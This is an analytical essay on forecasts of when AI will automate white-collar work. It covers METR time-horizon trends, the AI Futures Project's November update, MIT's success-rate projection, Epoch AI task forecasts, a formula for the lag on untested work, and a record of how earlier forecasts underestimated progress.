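In August, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. All three assumed development would go as fast as technically feasible.

Their forecast dates moved much earlier in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributes a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a pace by November. The forecasters kept only the simulated futures that matched this pace. The median date in those futures for a "superhuman AI researcher", which would replace a company's human researchers, is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations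 give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

All the forecasters now think this milestone will probably come in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

These dates rely heavily on one uncertain measurement. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true overall acceleration were anywhere from a factor of 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, AI's contribution would be a factor of only about 1.2 if it still accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues also published the November forecast quickly and couldn't establish why their model had been so wrong. Extending the results from AI research to all white-collar work has even less support, because the inputs to the new forecast come mainly from AI companies and include very little about managing staff or interviewing a client's employees.

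### MIT's projection to 2030

Mertens and colleagues extrapolate success rates instead of task lengths. In their study of written work tasks, the share of unusable answers halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. The best models failed about 30% of 90-minute tasks in the third quarter of 2025. If that failure rate halves every 2.5 years, it will be about 9% at the start of 2030.

Doing this for tasks of different lengths gives a projected success rate of 88% to 97% by 2030. The rate is 85% to 96% for work as good as an average worker's, and 78% to 91% for work that is better. Mertens and colleagues consider this a particularly fast scenario because limits on computing power or slower progress in hardware and algorithms could reduce growth. They think governments still have time to prepare, because AI is improving broadly over several years rather than suddenly mastering whole groups of tasks.

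The projection excludes the 37% of O\*NET tasks that GPT-4 filtered out. If models could do 92% of the other tasks and none of the excluded ones, they could do 58% of the full list. Even 58% is generous, because most of the included tasks are only partly text-based.

The date also depends on the starting level. Suppose models now succeed at 70% of one kind of work and 20% of another, and failures halve every 2.5 years in both. Models would reach 90% success in about four years on the first and seven and a half years on the second. Nobody knows the starting level for most untested work, let alone whether failures there decline at the same rate.

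### Three tasks at Epoch AI

A forecaster can avoid some of these assumptions by choosing real tasks and predicting when AI will do each one. Anson Ho of Epoch AI did this in February 2026 with three tasks from his own job, after AI agents had failed all of them.

| Task | Chance by the end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | 10% | Late 2027 |
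| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article into two publishing systems | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Ho used a different method for each task. For the website, he extended METR's trend, which suggested that AI systems would manage one-day tasks by December. The website would take a person familiar with the model several days, so he thought success by then was possible but unlikely.

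He found no useful trend for writing, so he relied on judgement. AI had improved at writing and would probably get better at the data analysis involved. But companies can't easily measure good writing, and they have more to gain from coding. The US has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, compared with roughly 350,000 writing jobs paying around $70,000.

Copying an article takes Ho about two hours, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those in METR's main results. If a model's horizon for this kind of work was three minutes in February, it would have to double 5.3 times to reach two hours. At Ho's rate of two doublings a year, that would happen in autumn 2028, close to his own forecast. At the latest rate for software, it would happen in autumn 2027.

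Software horizons have since grown faster than Ho expected, reaching about a week instead of a day, so his forecast for the website looks too cautious. But in October, Hong and colleagues ran tests at Epoch AI that included interactive data tools, and Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every output. Their results are averages for broad groups of tasks, so they don't settle the three forecasts.

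Ho expects to keep his job even once AI can do all three tasks. He thinks AI will do large parts of his current work between 2027 and 2029, while he moves to managing AI systems and to work that is hard to describe to them. He expects this arrangement to last "a handful more years" before AI can replace him.

### What a lag costs

We can calculate how much a lag in untested work would delay a forecast. Suppose that AI can handle only tasks 1/k as long in untested work as in tested work, and that both horizons double every d months. Untested work then reaches any given level later by

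delay = d × log₂(k)

With d at 3.6 months, a tenfold lag costs 12 months and a hundredfold lag costs 24.

Estimates of k vary with the type of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tests, horizons are two or three times shorter on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies and about 20 times longer on large software tasks that are cheap and easy to check. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* used such differences to explain why AI with a one-hour software horizon hadn't automated many tasks that take people far less time.

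| Lag (k) | Example | Delay if horizons double every 3.6 months | Delay at METR's earlier rate of 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Ordinary tasks inside AI companies | 5 months | 9 months |
| 10 | – | 12 months | 23 months |
| 40 | Operating a computer by sight, low estimate | 19 months | 37 months |
| 100 | Operating a computer by sight, high estimate | 24 months | 47 months |
| 1,000 | – | 36 months | 70 months |

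Because the delay grows with the logarithm of k, a forecaster doesn't need to know the lag very precisely. At the current rate, mistaking a lag of 40 for one of 100 changes the date by less than five months. Errors in the tested horizon have similarly small effects. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in METR's human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would move the date by a little over four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, although it could still be biased if better-qualified people attempted the harder tasks.

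A difference in growth rates matters much more. Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks in some kind of untested work, and the job requires 160-hour tasks. The length of the tasks AI can do would have to double 7.3 times.

| Doubling time for the untested work | Time needed | Date, starting in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 26 months | Early 2029 |
| 12 months | 88 months | Spring 2034 |
| 20 months, METR's 2025 estimate for self-driving | 146 months | Early 2039 |

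On METR's software tasks, AI should reach tasks that take people 160 hours in mid-2027. Its lower current ability at untested work delays that milestone there by about a year and a half, while slower improvement could delay it by more than a decade. Forecasters have some measurements of current ability but hardly any of the rate of improvement, because measuring that requires testing the same kind of work repeatedly.

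The captured share determines how much of a job must wait until AI can do the untested work. If the share is 12.5%, AI that can do only the tested work lets the accountant get at most 14% more done. If the share is 80%, the accountant could get up to five times as much done. The date for full automation would be the same in both cases, but the accountant's possible output before then would be very different.

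The calculation also assumes that longer tasks are harder. But an interview with a nervous employee may take only half an hour, and an AI that can't do it probably lacks a skill other than the ability to work on long tasks. The horizon for such work might stay close to zero for years, then rise suddenly when a developer finds a way to train the missing skill.

### Will untested work catch up quickly?

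Forecasters with short timelines expect AI to speed up its own development. Companies could then use automated researchers to improve whatever AI still does badly, so AI should also improve faster at work that benchmarks don't test. The AI Futures Project's forecasters also think AI is getting better at research taste, which includes judging which experiments are worth running. Their August update mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers.

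METR's November update is less encouraging about judgement that is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results weaken the case for short timelines if research depends on the same sort of judgement. But they are first measurements, so they don't show how fast models are improving, and the evaluations models designed may still have been close to useful.

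Some short-timeline forecasters also have doubts. Lifland expects a shortage of suitable training data to delay progress a little where AI-generated data isn't good enough. Halstead thinks poor reasoning habits or misaligned behaviour might limit AI's usefulness even as its technical skills improve.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the lag is already large and growing. He estimates that 80%-success horizons extrapolated from METR's trend are 33 times as long as those on real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. For the *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. Redwood Research estimates that the lag is only a factor of two or three and doesn't think it is growing rapidly.

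OpenAI's published success rates for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks allow a rough check. Fitting METR's type of curve through the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, so it doubled every five months. A working week is about 18 times as long as the October horizon. At 3.6 months per doubling, OpenAI's internal work would be 15 months behind METR's tests, but at five months per doubling the horizon on that work would take 21 months to reach a working week, and the gap would keep growing.

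This supports Naam on the direction but suggests a smaller lag at 50% success. However, it relies on only two points per month and on tasks that researchers chose to delegate.

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that better models are only the first stage. Companies then have to develop useful products, and people and institutions have to change how they work. Where mistakes are dangerous, companies may have to gain experience slowly before they can let AI do more, as with self-driving cars. If so, some of the ability to do untested work can come only from doing it, and faster computer-based research won't replace years of use. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by models' poor results on METR's open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

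Part of this disagreement is about what to forecast. The AI Futures Project predicts when AI could automate white-collar work, while Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with when it will change the economy. AI might be able to do an accountant's whole job in 2028 but still not be doing most accounting in 2035. But they do disagree about whether AI can learn such a job without years of experience in real firms. I think the short-timeline forecasters have better evidence for work that companies can simulate and grade, such as programming. For work that depends on people's reactions or on outcomes years later, nobody has measured AI's progress well enough to rule out either view.

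### Almost everyone expected too little

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress most. AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

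| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
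| Effects on GDP and employment by now | None large (most forecasters) | None large |

Todd was more optimistic than most about both benchmarks. He says he had expected growth between the older, slower trend and the faster one since 2024, but the faster trend continued. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

Others made similar mistakes. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a 24-hour software horizon by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate for the best model reached about 12 hours within weeks, though with a range of 5 to 66. Forecasts over shorter periods have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for the end of 2025 were about right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath,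 fairly close on two other benchmarks, and 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one such problem in September 2026. Todd had also expected a larger gap between answering difficult questions with known answers and finding new results. Skill at tested problems carried over to untested ones much faster than he expected, which is some evidence for short timelines. But because mathematicians can check a proof, that evidence may apply less to work such as giving advice, which employers often can't check for years.

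Revenue is better evidence than benchmark scores of whether AI can do jobs, because customers decide whether AI is worth paying for. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, and Anthropic had about $65 billion. This shows that AI is useful, but not that it can do whole jobs, because people also pay for help with parts of a task. Even $100 billion a year is less than a tenth of what US employers pay managers.

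The record on usefulness at work is more mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by August the estimate was 70% to 90%. But Second Thoughts points out that the 65% mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The increase in productivity from AI was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI became far more useful to researchers within a year, or at least one of these estimates is badly wrong.

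Most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't have large effects on GDP and employment yet. This isn't evidence for long timelines, because Todd, who expected fast progress, predicted the same. The record is a good reason to expect earlier dates for tested work, but almost none of the forecasts that people can score so far were about AI doing an entire job.
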